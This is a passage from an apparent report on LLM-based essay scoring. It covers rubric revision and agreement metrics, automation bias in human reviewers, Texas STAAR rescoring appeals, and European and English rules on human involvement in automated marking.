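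They also compared two ways of deciding whether to keep a change. A simple check on new answers led to a final QWK of 0.46, with new errors in 7.8% of the decisions that had been right. A stricter check, which required statistical evidence that a change did little harm, gave almost the same QWK, 0.45, and cut the new errors to 3.2%. The slightly lower QWK seems worth accepting, especially for a test whose students have already received scores under the earlier rubric.

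### Whether the wording controls the score

Revising a rubric helps only if the scorer follows the new wording. Human raters have to pass a qualifying test before they score, so a programme can check whether they have understood a new rule. The evidence on whether LLM scorers follow new wording is mixed.

Some evidence shows that the rubric matters a great deal. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) compared how cheap and expensive models scored exam answers. With a rubric, the models gave nearly the same scores, and the choice of model explained only 0.2% of the variation. Without one, scores rose and the models agreed less. However, nearly all of the rubric's effect came from the official answer it contained, and an essay question usually has no official answer. The falcon task is more direct evidence, because a new rule changed the scores it was meant to change.

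Other studies suggest that a rubric written for people may not suit a machine. *Learnable Assessment Skills for LLM-based Automated Scoring* (2026) compared expert rubrics with machine-revised ones on ten short-answer questions. A machine-revised rubric had the highest QWK on nine of them, and on the tenth the model did slightly better with no rubric. Kucia and colleagues also found that short instructions often worked better than long rubrics.

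Scores can also change when a rubric is reworded or reordered but its meaning stays the same. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) tested several scoring methods with an original rubric, a version with the criteria in reverse order and a reworded version. Methods that gave the model the rubric directly tended to show larger shifts than methods that adjusted the scores afterwards. If a team rewrites a criterion and agreement improves, part of the improvement may therefore come from the particular wording. The team can check this by also testing a reworded version of the new criterion, since a real clarification should improve agreement in either wording.

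The study of small models by Huang and colleagues raises a more basic doubt about whether a model that holds information about a criterion uses it separately when it scores. The pattern for the wrong criterion raised scores almost as much as the pattern for the right one. For emails and essays, the patterns for different criteria were distinguishable, so the models did represent the criteria to some extent. But the pattern for the relevance of the argument, one of the most distinct, had no detectable effect on scores, while the pattern for spelling and punctuation had the strongest general effect.

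If larger scorers work in the same way, a sharper definition of relevant evidence might change the model's overall assessment of an essay without making its evidence scores more accurate. But the researchers didn't rewrite any rubrics, and the typical model's scores correlated with human scores at only 0.41. The study gives a programme good reason to test its own scorer, but it is weak evidence of how a current commercial model will respond to a new rule.

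To test the new rule, the bypass team could take 30 essays that quote the article and make a second version of each, replacing only the quotations with accurate paraphrases. The machine would score both versions with the old rubric and the new one. If the rule works as intended, the two versions should get the same score for evidence under the new rubric, and their scores for organisation and grammar should be nearly the same as under the old one. If those other scores change, the machine is applying the rule to more than evidence.

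### Higher agreement with a worse rubric

A rubric tuned for agreement with human raters may copy their bad habits. Suppose raters tend to give longer essays higher scores than their arguments deserve. An automatic method that compares its scores with theirs might add a rule that a top essay has at least five developed paragraphs. QWK would rise, but the rubric would now contain a bias that nobody intended. Harada and colleagues acknowledge that QWK may not capture every aspect of scoring quality, and Pu and colleagues warn that agreement with human scores doesn't guarantee a valid assessment.

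The objection is strongest against methods that rely only on old scores. An expert who reads the five-paragraph rule can reject it, but experts have habits too, and those who trained the original raters may share the raters' habits. It helps to ask for a reason for each new rule that doesn't mention the scores, such as "paraphrase shows that the student understood the source" rather than "this is how our raters score."

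Tuning a rubric can also narrow what it rewards, because people agree most easily about things they can count. Center for Assessment praises a revision from a 2014 study of short-answer scoring that replaced "a thorough and accurate explanation" with a required concept and two details, and it considers that the scores remained valid. That may well be true for a short reading question, but on a long essay the same change would let a student earn the top score with a correct concept, two details and a poor explanation of how they are connected. Center for Assessment also cautions that a revised rubric has to keep the purpose and rigour of the question.

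A Korean study suggests how much easily agreed criteria can affect a total score. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) examined scores for six student essays and 24 essays by language models, on a rubric with 16 criteria and 100 points. The models' essays scored an average of 18.35 points higher. Two criteria, correct spelling conventions and a suitable register, accounted for 44.7% of that gap. The models' essays received full marks for spelling conventions in all 72 ratings. The exact figures may not apply elsewhere, because the study had only six student essays and its three raters had helped develop the rubric. But a team that raised agreement by moving points from argument to spelling would give such polish even more weight.

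Agreement still matters. If two trained raters often disagree about what counts as evidence, a student's score depends partly on who reads the essay, and a clearer rule is fairer to everyone. But a clear rule can be a bad one. ETS advises evaluators of a scoring procedure to consider whether it changes the skill being measured, as well as whether it makes scores more reliable.

Experts can check a revised rubric against a small set of responses that succeed in unusual ways, such as a persuasive essay with no conventional introduction, or one that develops a single piece of evidence in great depth. Before the revision, they agree on scores for these responses and write down their reasons. Afterwards, people and the machine score the responses again with the new rubric. If the essay with one well-developed piece of evidence drops from the top level to the middle, the experts have to decide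 whether they intended this, even if agreement on ordinary essays has gone up.

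## How well reviewers catch errors

The example with 10,000 essays assumed that readers recognise every serious error they see. In practice, reviewers miss some, and they may miss more when the machine's score is already on the screen. Rigissa Megalokonomou, an economist who has tested this on teachers, told Monash University's *AI blind spot* that people are usually reassured about AI decisions by being told a human will check them. Few experiments have tested how well such checks work in marking, and they measure different things.

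### Anchoring and automation bias

Anchoring is the tendency to make a judgement close to a number one has just seen. An expert who would otherwise give an essay 10 out of 20 may give it 12 after seeing a machine score of 14, even without deciding to trust the machine. A score of 14 from a colleague could have the same effect.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them, so the bias depends on where a score comes from. An expert with this bias might notice that an essay the program gave the top score never uses its second source, but assume that the program found something the expert missed and leave the score in place.

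*The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of mistake that people make with automated aids. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, such as a contradiction that a machine's rationale doesn't mention. A commission error is following wrong advice, such as a claim that an essay has no conclusion when its last paragraph is one. In an older experiment by Skitka and colleagues, people using a reliable but imperfect aid had an omission error rate of 55% and a commission error rate close to 100%. They were not marking essays, so those rates may not apply to reviewers.

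Both biases raise agreement statistics. In the anchoring example, the gap between the machine's score and the expert's shrinks from four points to two, and the squared disagreement used to calculate QWK falls from 16 to 4. The gap shrinks because the expert's score is now wrong too, while the machine's error is unchanged.

Exact agreement rises in the same way. Suppose a machine gets 20 of 100 essays wrong. An expert who scored them blind and made no mistakes would agree with it on 80. If the expert sees the machine's scores first and leaves half of the errors uncorrected, they agree on 90, but the expert's accuracy falls from 100% to 90%. Two reviewers who see the same wrong scores will also agree with each other more often, so high agreement between reviewers doesn't show that their scores are correct.

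### An experiment with planted errors

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student exercise with a wrong score of 5 out of 10. The exercise had five answers, and the teachers had a list showing which were correct. The fair mark was 8 in the harsh version, where four answers were correct, and 2 in the lenient version, where only one was. Half of the teachers read that a colleague had given the 5, and the other half read that an AI system had. Each teacher then entered the mark they thought the work deserved.

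The researchers measured how far the teacher's mark was from the fair mark. For the harsh score of 5, this gap averaged about 1.4 points when the score came from a colleague and 1.6 when it came from the AI, a difference of 0.20 points, or about 14%. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated the effect of the AI label at 0.30 points, or 22%.

For the lenient score, the average distance from the fair mark was about 1.9 points with the human label and 1.8 with the AI label, a difference that is not statistically significant. The estimate is imprecise, however, and an effect as large as the one for harsh scores would fit the data. The finding about harsh AI scores means that the label mattered more for harsh errors, not that they are harder to correct, since teachers ended further from the fair mark in the lenient version whichever label they saw.

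Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of the effect to beliefs about the AI's ability. That explanation is less well supported than the main result, because the teachers gave their opinions after they had marked the work, and in both versions they rated the human grader as more able than the AI.

The experiment isolates automation bias well, because only the label differed between the two groups. It can't measure anchoring, because every teacher saw a 5 and there was no third group that marked the same work without seeing a score.

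The averages also don't show how many teachers caught the error. An average distance of 1.5 points could mean that half of them changed the 5 to an 8 and half kept the 5, or that all of them changed it to 6.5. A testing programme would want to know which, because in the first case it could look for the reviewers who never change anything.

The task was also much easier than real reviewing. Teachers had the list in front of them and only had to count the correct answers. Errors in essay scores take more work to find, so teachers might miss more of them, although they might also trust a machine less to score essays. The teachers knew that no student would be affected, which may have made them less careful than usual.

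The same three researchers have registered a follow-up that would fill two of these gaps. In *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (2025), they planned to have about 1,500 teachers mark short examples of student work with no AI score, with an AI score, or with an AI score and a one-sentence rationale. Some of the AI scores would be deliberately wrong. The study could show how often teachers reject a wrong score and whether a rationale affects how often they do, but the registry entry contains no results. A second registered experiment, *Teacher Biases and AI*, will test whether access to AI narrows the differences between teachers' grades. Grades could become more similar because teachers mark more accurately or because the AI influences them all in the same direction, so that result will need an independent benchmark too.

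The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment outside marking in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. The same may happen in marking, where many systems let a reviewer approve a score with one click but require a written justification to change it. A programme could even out the effort by asking for a line of evidence in both cases.

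Warnings may also help. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran three experiments in a medical setting and found that telling people about the AI's errors and biases reduced its influence on their decisions. The effect of a single warning may wear off over weeks of marking.

### Graders who scored first and then saw the model's score

In *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring*, Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024) had ten trainee teachers with no marking experience and five experienced teachers score 50 English essays by Chinese high-school students. The teachers then saw a score and an explanation from a fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old, and could revise their own scores. The researchers compared the initial and revised scores with the marks that experienced teachers had originally given the essays.

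The novices' average QWK rose from 0.5256 to 0.6609. For the experts, one version of the paper gives a rise from 0.7117 to 0.7734, and another gives a rise from 0.6965 to 0.7360. With only five experts, neither rise was statistically significant (p = 0.13 and p = 0.37).

Graders' QWK can rise after they see the model's output even if they catch none of its errors. In the version with the lower expert figures, neither group did better with the model's help than the model did alone, so a grader who copied all its scores would have matched or beaten the assisted graders. The model had also learned from marks by the same kind of teacher who set the benchmark, so following it would bring a grader closer to the benchmark even where the model and the benchmark shared a bias.

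Novices changed 69.5% of their scores, and 60% of those changes brought them closer to the benchmark. Experts changed only 26%, and 84.6% of their changes were improvements. For every 100 scores, novices improved about 42 and changed another 28 without improving them, while experts improved 22 and changed four without improving them. The experts were much better at telling good advice from bad, although they also ignored some good advice. An expert who always chose the better of the two scores would have reached a QWK of about 0.80.

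Xiao and colleagues also looked separately at essays for which the model's confidence was below 0.2. Experts had a QWK of 0.6809 on these, novices 0.5680 and the model 0.5478. Because the essays were chosen by the model's confidence and not by whether its scores were wrong, the group probably includes some good scores and leaves out the errors the model made confidently.

The experts outperformed the model, so they did not simply copy it on these essays, but this does not show how much its scores influenced them. The novices' final performance was close to the model's, perhaps because they followed it, but they might have ended up there anyway, since their QWK on all 50 essays was only 0.5256 before they saw its scores. To measure anchoring, the researchers would need to measure how far each grader moved towards the model's score on essays it had scored wrongly. They would also need a second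 group of graders who revised their scores without seeing the model's, because a second look can change a score by itself.

The experts' scores, especially for language, became less spread out after they saw the model's scores. Xiao and colleagues interpret this as greater consensus, but it could also happen if the experts anchored on the model's scores.

### Teaching assistants who kept 88.7% of the AI's judgements

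In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026) tested a system called FeedbackWriter with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants in an economics course at the University of Michigan. For each of about 35 rubric items, GPT-4o highlighted the relevant sentences in an essay, judged whether the student had met it, and suggested a comment. The teaching assistants could adopt, edit or discard the comments, and could reverse a judgement with a click. Each teaching assistant used the system for one of the two assignments and worked without AI suggestions on the other.

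Students who got feedback through the system wrote revisions that scored 0.50 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average student to about the 70th percentile. However, GPT-4o scored the revisions using the same method that had produced the judgements behind the feedback, so if it had wrongly marked a point as missing, adding that point would raise the student's score. Students with AI-assisted feedback did no better on a later test of the same material, which people marked without knowing who had received which feedback.

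The assistants kept 88.7% of the AI's judgements and reversed 11.3%. They may have kept a judgement because they checked it and agreed, because they were unsure, or because they had not looked. An assistant who never opened the essays would have kept 100%. Without an independent check, the 88.7% is weak evidence of how accurate the AI was or how many of its errors the assistants found.

Lu and colleagues did have an independent check, made for a different purpose. An expert judged every rubric item in 60 randomly chosen essays, which took more than 13 hours, and the AI's judgements matched the expert's on 84.6% of the 2,100 items. If the expert was right, the AI was wrong about 15.4% of the time. The assistants reversed only 11.3% of its judgements. Even if every reversal corrected an error, the assistants would have caught only 73% of the errors, leaving about four judgements in every 100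 wrong.

The true figure may be much lower. Some reversals were probably mistakes, and the paper also reports an average of 2.83 reversals per essay, which would be about 8% of judgements. At that rate, the assistants caught at most about half of the errors. The comparison is rough because a single expert set the standard and the 60 essays were a sample.

Reversals fell from about 4.6 per essay on the first assignment to 0.7 on the second. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to clearer rubrics, which is plausible because they had worked on the wording with the instructors. But different assistants used the system each time, and the second group may have been less inclined to overrule it. Separate accuracy figures for the two assignments would help show which explanation is right.

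In interviews, the assistants said they made up their own minds before looking at the AI's judgement. They said the AI tended to be too strict, and that this suited them. If it marked an item as missing, they looked for it and could easily see when the AI was wrong. If it marked an item as satisfied, they had less reason to look, and one admitted that "I might skip over something." This is an omission error in the sense above, and reviewers are usually unaware of making one.

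### Three ways to organise a review

The experiments used different review designs, and a programme has to choose between them too.

| Design | Independence | Cost | Use of the rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind second scoring | The reviewer's score is independent of the machine's | A full reading of every response, plus adjudication of large gaps | None at first, but an adjudicator can read it |
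| Score first, then reveal | The first score is independent, but the revised one is not | A full reading, plus time to compare and revise | The reviewer checks it against notes from the blind reading |
| Approval of a displayed score | None | Possibly the lowest, but only if the reviewer reads less | Available from the start, when it can also mislead |

Blind second scoring, which Texas and New Zealand both use, gives the clearest evidence about the machine's scoring. It doesn't show which score is right when the two differ, and it needs a rule for how large a difference must be to matter. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) describes a system that replaces one of two raters with GPT-4 and, like the ACT, adds the two scores unless they are more than one point apart. If GPT-4 gives a 5 to an essay that deserves a 4, and the human rater gives it a 4, the student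 gets a 9 instead of an 8, and nobody reviews the essay again because the scores are only one point apart.

Reviewers who score the work first and then see the machine's score can correct their own slips and follow the steps for checking a rationale. The value of this method depends on keeping both scores. If the programme stores only the revised score, it loses the independent evidence and can't tell whether the reviewer made a sensible correction or just deferred to the machine. Reviewers may also rush the first score once they know they can change it.

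Approval is the most convenient design and the easiest to do badly. Its one real advantage is that the machine may point out something the reviewer would have missed, as several of Lu's assistants said had happened. But a persuasive rationale can also draw the reviewer's attention to the passages that support a wrong score and away from the rest of the essay.

A programme in which reviewers approve or change the machine's score can measure how much seeing that score influences them. It could select 400 responses at random, then have reviewers score 200 of them blind and review the other 200 with the machine's score shown. If reviewers agree with the machine on 80% of the first group and 90% of the second, seeing the score has probably raised agreement by about ten percentage points. Senior experts would then have to score some of both groups blind to find out how much of the increase came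 from better marking.

For most programmes, the best compromise is probably to have reviewers score the work before seeing the machine's score wherever an error would do real harm, such as near a cut score. Elsewhere, reviewers can be shown the machine's score and asked to approve it, with a small sample scored blind. Scoring everything blind would be safer but would give up most of the savings that led the programme to use a machine.

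### Time, fatigue and expertise

Approval saves time only when the reviewer skips some of the reading. Copeland (2026), in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, calculates the workload for a class of 50 students who each write a 1,500-word essay. An instructor who reads every essay once and writes 200 words of feedback on each reads 75,000 words and writes 10,000, for a total of 85,000. At 250 words a minute, each essay takes six minutes to read and the whole class takes five hours, so a reviewer who approves an essay in 40 seconds can't have read it all.

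The time spent on each response is therefore an easily recorded warning sign. A long run of very fast approvals should be checked, but a slow review wasn't necessarily a careful one, since the reviewer may have left the browser window open while doing something else. In Lu's study, assistants took about as long with AI suggestions as without them, according to the logs, although several said that the system saved time. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) mentions a similar gap among software developers, who took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had finished 20% faster. A programme should measure review times itself rather than rely on opinions such as the experts' rating of 4.4 out of 5 for efficiency in the study by Xiao and colleagues.

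Tired reviewers may slow down or stop checking carefully. Heather Van Otterloo, a middle-school English teacher, told Schwartz (2025), in *Is It Ethical to Use AI to Grade?*, that fatigue sets in about halfway through a stack of essays. She may then leave out a comment she would have written earlier, or mark a little more leniently. Fatigue seems likely to cause more errors to be missed when reviewers approve existing scores, because they can just keep clicking, while someone scoring from scratch still has to produce a score. None of these studies measured that difference. Shorter sessions and a shuffled order would at least stop the same students' essays from always coming last.

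Expertise helps, but the evidence doesn't support relying on it alone. In the study by Xiao and colleagues, experienced teachers chose their revisions much better than trainees did. But in the Greek experiment, the effect of the AI label did not vary significantly with years of teaching. It was largest among teachers who were younger, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. These differences were uncertain, but they give no good reason to choose reviewers for their confidence with technology.

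Catching errors also depends on knowing the subject. *When LLMs Help* (2026) compared an LLM with teaching assistants of different levels of expertise in a university course on mathematical proofs and found substantial disagreement about grades. A reviewer who can't follow the proof can't tell which grade is right, and may accept the LLM's because its explanation sounds confident.

### Test cases with known errors

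A programme can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting errors in their work. Experts choose responses whose scores they firmly agree on, attach a wrong score to each, and mix them into the reviewers' ordinary work. If reviewers normally see a rationale with each score, the planted scores need rationales too, and some of these should be persuasive. Crediting an essay with a quotation from the wrong source is a better test than criticising its spelling under the wrong criterion.

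The test must also include correct scores, because a reviewer who changed every score would catch every planted error. Suppose a reviewer sees 50 planted errors and 150 correct scores over several weeks, corrects 30 of the errors, and wrongly changes six of the correct scores. The detection rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and the rate of false corrections is 4%.

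The programme has to decide in advance what counts as catching an error. If an essay deserves an 8 and the reviewer moves it from 5 to 6, the reviewer has noticed that the score was too low, but the student still has the wrong mark. Counting only corrections that reach the agreed score, or come within one point of it on a long scale, avoids the ambiguity in the Greek results.

If the wrong scores planted to test reviewers are too obvious, reviewers will catch them more often than they catch real errors. Reviewers who spot one may also be unusually alert for the next hour. Spreading the planted scores thinly and placing some late in each session reduces this effect and helps measure fatigue. The programme has to remove them before it reports results, so that no student receives a deliberately wrong score.

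Programmes can also use a fixed set of essays with known scores to check the machine. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that upgrading a model to a newer version could shift its scores by up to 13% of the scale. Scoring the same 20 essays before and after a change detected four of five such shifts. Reviewers who see one essay at a time are unlikely to notice that the machine has changed.

### How many errors a review catches

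The number of errors that a review corrects depends on three quantities:

$$\text{errors caught} = \text{errors present} \times \text{share of them routed to review} \times \text{share of those detected}$$

In the earlier example, a machine gave 500 of 10,000 essays a seriously wrong score, and the 1,000 essays with the lowest confidence contained 200 of those errors. The share routed to review was therefore 40%. With a detection rate of 60%, the result is

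$$500 \times 0.40 \times 0.60 = 120$$

The reviewers correct 120 errors and miss 80 in the essays they read. Another 300 errors are in essays that nobody reads. If the reviewers wrongly change 4% of the 800 correct scores they see, they create 32 new errors, so the number of wrong scores falls from 500 to 412.

The 60% detection rate is the least certain of these numbers. Given the margin of error from the test cases alone, reviewers could catch between about 92 and 148 errors. The real rate may also be lower because low-confidence essays are harder to score than the clear cases that experts would choose for a test.

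The formula can still help a programme decide where to spend its money. If better training or a different review design raised the detection rate from 60% to 80%, reviewers would catch 40 more errors without reading any more essays. If the programme instead had them read 1,000 more essays, chosen at random from the other 9,000, those essays would contain about 33 errors, and reviewers would catch about 20 of them at the 60% rate.

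## Rescoring on appeal

An appeal can bring a human reader to an essay that no selection rule picked out, because a teacher or parent can question a score however confident the engine was. In Texas, an appeal can get a person to read an essay that the engine automatically gave a zero. However, schools only appeal scores they think are too low, so appeals reveal almost nothing about essays that the engine scores too high.

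### Requests and results in Texas

Menchaca reported in October 2026 that requests to rescore written answers on the Texas reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. People did all the rescoring, and in 2026 they raised more than 13,300 scores, about one for every five requests.

The success rate had been higher the year before. According to News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025), about 28% of the 2025 requests had led to a change by the end of July, when the state was still reviewing requests. We would expect the rate to fall if districts submitted their strongest cases first and more doubtful ones later.

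The growth since 2024 is harder to interpret. Dallas says it alone requested reviews of more than 4,600 answers that year, more than the figure for the whole state. Perhaps Dallas counted answers and the state counted tests. More requests also don't necessarily mean worse scoring. Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, told Menchaca that superintendents had heard about the process from one another and from the news.

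In September 2026, the state announced extra credit for about 27,200 students in grades 6 to 8 and English I. This was separate from these appeals and followed the state's annual review of "text entry" answers, which the engine does not score. The Gilmer Mirror (2026), in *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve*, gives the agency's example of a student who typed "ferst" when the correct answer was "first". The errors occurred because the scoring rules did not cover such answers.

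### Comparing the engine with human scorers

The engine had given 58% of the scores that went up on appeal in 2026, and people had given the other 42%. But people review only about a quarter of all scores, and the engine's score stands for the rest. If schools appealed engine and human scores at the same rate, and both were equally likely to go up on appeal, the engine's share would be about 75%. On these rough figures, a human score was about twice as likely as an engine score to be appealed and raised.

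This doesn't show that people score less accurately, because Texas sends them many of the difficult responses, on which any two scorers are more likely to differ. The 2026 share also covers both short answers and essays, while the appeals may include a larger proportion of essays.

We also don't know whether the engine or a person first scored the responses that schools appealed. If the engine scored 75% of them, then about 16% of appeals against engine scores succeeded, compared with 35% of appeals against human scores. If the engine scored only 58%, both success rates would be about 21%. The state could settle this by publishing the number of appeals against engine scores and against human scores, preferably with separate figures for essays and short answers.

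### Why a second score may be higher

Texas does not lower a score on appeal, so a second reading can raise scores overall even if the first scores were correct on average.

In the state's 2024 random sample of essays, the engine and human raters gave different scores for ideas 41–51% of the time. If half of those differences were in the student's favour, a second reading would raise 20–25% of the scores. About 21% of all appeals statewide succeeded in 2026. The comparison is rough, partly because appeals include short answers, on which scorers agree more often. But ordinary variation between scorers could explain much of the appeal success rate.

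The agency gave a similar explanation to Michelle Rinehart, superintendent of the small Alpine district, where about 37% of 79 appealed tests gained points. An official wrote that writing scores inherently vary and that districts usually appeal only when a change is reasonably likely. Rinehart accepted the point about variation but objected that the state treats the scores as exact when it rates schools.

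A Texas court also pointed out a limit of rescoring after several districts sued the state, partly over its use of automated scoring. In a July 2025 opinion ruling against the districts, Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that a rescore can show whether the engine and a person agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right'".

Ordinary variation is a much weaker explanation for the third-grade results in 2025. Dallas appealed about 450 third-grade tests, and 85% received higher scores. In nearly 40% of cases, the score rose by at least four points on a ten-point scale. Statewide, about 70% of appealed third-grade tests received higher scores. If second readings were equally likely to be higher or lower, at most half would be higher. Schools choose to appeal scores that look too low, which raises the share of increases, but so many four-point gains suggest a systematic difference between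 the first scoring and the second.

The difference could come from the engine, the original human raters or unusually generous rescoring. Senior experts could find out which by scoring a mix of appealed and unappealed third-grade essays without knowing an essay's earlier scores or whether it had been appealed.

Third-grade essays also drew attention when *TEA releases STAAR results for grades 3-8*, from the Texas teachers' association ATPE, pointed out that no third-grader in the state had received full credit. The engine may be biased against top scores, but people also score some of these essays, and they apparently gave no full marks either. A very demanding question or rubric is at least as likely to be the reason.

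### The dispute over zeros

Complaints about the engine began with its first use in December 2023, when more students than before got a zero for their writing. NBC DFW reported that superintendents in Dallas and Fort Worth doubted the results because their students were making good progress on other tests.

The state blamed a change in the rubric. According to The Texas Tribune, the only way to get a zero in December 2022 had been to leave the answer blank. Under the new rubric, a response could get a zero if it lacked any coherent structure or evidence. The agency added that many of the December students were retaking the test, so comparing them with first-time test takers was misleading.

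ESC Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts*, from a regional education service centre, says the zeros were right because students had gone off topic or failed to answer the question. Educators could only partly check this. The Texas Education Agency let district coordinators make an appointment to view zero-scoring responses that contained text, but for test security reasons it would not discuss the scoring or the rubric at these appointments.

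The rubric, the students and the scoring method had all changed, so the rise in zeros alone could not show whether the engine was at fault. To isolate the engine's effect, people could have scored a random sample of the December 2023 essays with the new rubric, without seeing the engine's scores. To measure the rubric's effect, the same people could have scored some December 2022 essays with the new rubric. The 2024 technical report gives reassuring figures for the engine in spring 2024, but its random sample apparently left out the automatic zeros.

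### The state's defence and its critics

The state defends automated scoring mainly on practical grounds. Spokesperson Jake Kobersky told Menchaca that scoring every essay by hand would take four to five times as many people, cost another $15 million to $20 million a year and delay the results. The agency told The Austin Chronicle that it had saved about $9.8 million between 2023 and 2024. Kobersky also said that the system "keeps human judgment at the center of scoring".

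Officials also stress how few scores change. San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026) reports that scores changed for less than 0.5% of all written answers on the reading tests. This isn't an error rate, because nobody appealed the great majority of the answers. The 21% success rate isn't one either, since schools chose which answers to appeal.

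Critics are concerned about trust as well as accuracy. After more than a third of the district's appealed tests received higher scores for a second year, the Dallas superintendent, Stephanie Elizalde, said that a single year of such results might be an outlier, but that she saw a second as "a pattern". She wanted changes to the system but didn't necessarily want to abandon the engine. David DeMatthews, a professor of educational leadership at the University of Texas, told The Austin Chronicle that the rescoring results were worrying but did not prove that the engine was lowering scores. He was more concerned that people would gradually stop checking it.

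Andrew Ho, a Harvard professor who advises Texas on its tests and testified for the state, attributed the low scores to a real decline in achievement. He may be right about the overall trend, but a decline would not explain why so many third-grade scores rose when people reread the same essays.

### Who gets a second reading

According to the Texas Assessment Program's *Reporting Events*, a school district must submit a family's appeal through the state's testing system and include a purchase order number. The district pays $50 if the score does not improve. At that price, the unsuccessful requests in 2026 would have cost districts about $2.6 million, or about $190 for every score that went up.

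A large district can spread that risk over thousands of tests. Arlington spent more than $200,000 on rescoring and got "slightly improved" results, according to The Dallas Express. But The Austin Chronicle reported that 38 Arlington campuses received higher scores, which in some cases raised a school's rating from an F to a D.

Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas had 59 tests rescored, and seven students went from failing English to passing. Some of them no longer had to take a remedial class. The principal, Ben Jones, said that parents at the school, most of whom have low incomes, would be unlikely to risk $50 on a rescore themselves.

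Most districts do not appeal. Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026), which summarises Menchaca's article, says that more than 250 of the state's roughly 1,200 districts and charter networks submitted requests. Nearly 90% of those that did had at least one score raised. Some districts that did not appeal, such as North East, had reviewed their results and decided that appeals would not help. But if two districts have equally inaccurate scores and only one appeals, only that district's students and rating benefit.

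Families can also have little time to seek a rescore. For the December 2025 tests, the Texas Education Agency let districts submit requests between 15 and 29 January. Families could not see the results online until 28 January, so a parent who first saw a surprising score there had about a day to persuade the district to submit a request.

Texas has since made some rescoring automatic. If a student is one point below the next performance level, a person rescores the essay. The Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level* explains that a 2025 law, House Bill 8, requires this from the 2027–28 school year, but the agency started with the December 2025 high-school tests. A Texas Legislature amendment to the bill specified that schools would not pay for the rescoring.

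This is an improvement for students whose families or districts would not have appealed. The rule still leaves out a student two points short, even if the essay deserves four more. According to Bot Mutiny, one district used paid requests for students in that position. Also, nobody rereads the essays of students just above the line. A state may reasonably prefer to err in students' favour, but some of the resulting rise in pass rates will come from ordinary variation between scorers.

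### Rules on human involvement

Texas lets an engine's score stand unless a selection rule or an appeal triggers human review. European rules are stricter. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the EU since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A machine score that decided whether a student graduated would probably have such an effect, but a score on a practice quiz would not.

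The right has exceptions. An organisation may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises them and protects the person's interests. In the first two cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

The EU's data protection authorities advise that human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. A reviewer who clicks "approve" on each essay after a few seconds would be unlikely to meet that standard. The United Kingdom rewrote its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows more automated decisions but also refers to "meaningful human involvement".

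England's exams regulator, Ofqual, has a stricter rule for the qualifications it oversees. In its 2024 policy on AI, it said that using AI as the sole marker of students' work would not comply with its regulations, because marking requires human judgement. An exam board could still use AI to check human marking. Ofqual's aims included fairness to students, valid qualifications, public confidence and room for innovation.

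In England, unlike in Texas, an appeal can lower a mark as well as raise it. Since 2016, Ofqual has also instructed GCSE and A level reviewers to correct marking errors, not to replace one reasonable mark with another. If a first marker gives an essay 14 and a reviewer would have given it 15, the 14 should stand as long as it is defensible. These rules remove most of the upward drift that the Texas rules allow, but students may be reluctant to appeal if their mark could fall.

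The EU's AI Act classes AI systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. Under Article 14, developers must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override its output. Under Article 26, a school or exam board that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires a person to mark every essay.

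Some systems may be exempt from the high-risk rules because they only support human work. The Act's example is a program that checks a teacher's past grades and flags possible inconsistencies with the teacher's usual pattern. A program that scores essays itself would be much harder to exempt.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as 2 December 2027, so schools and exam boards should check the current timetable.
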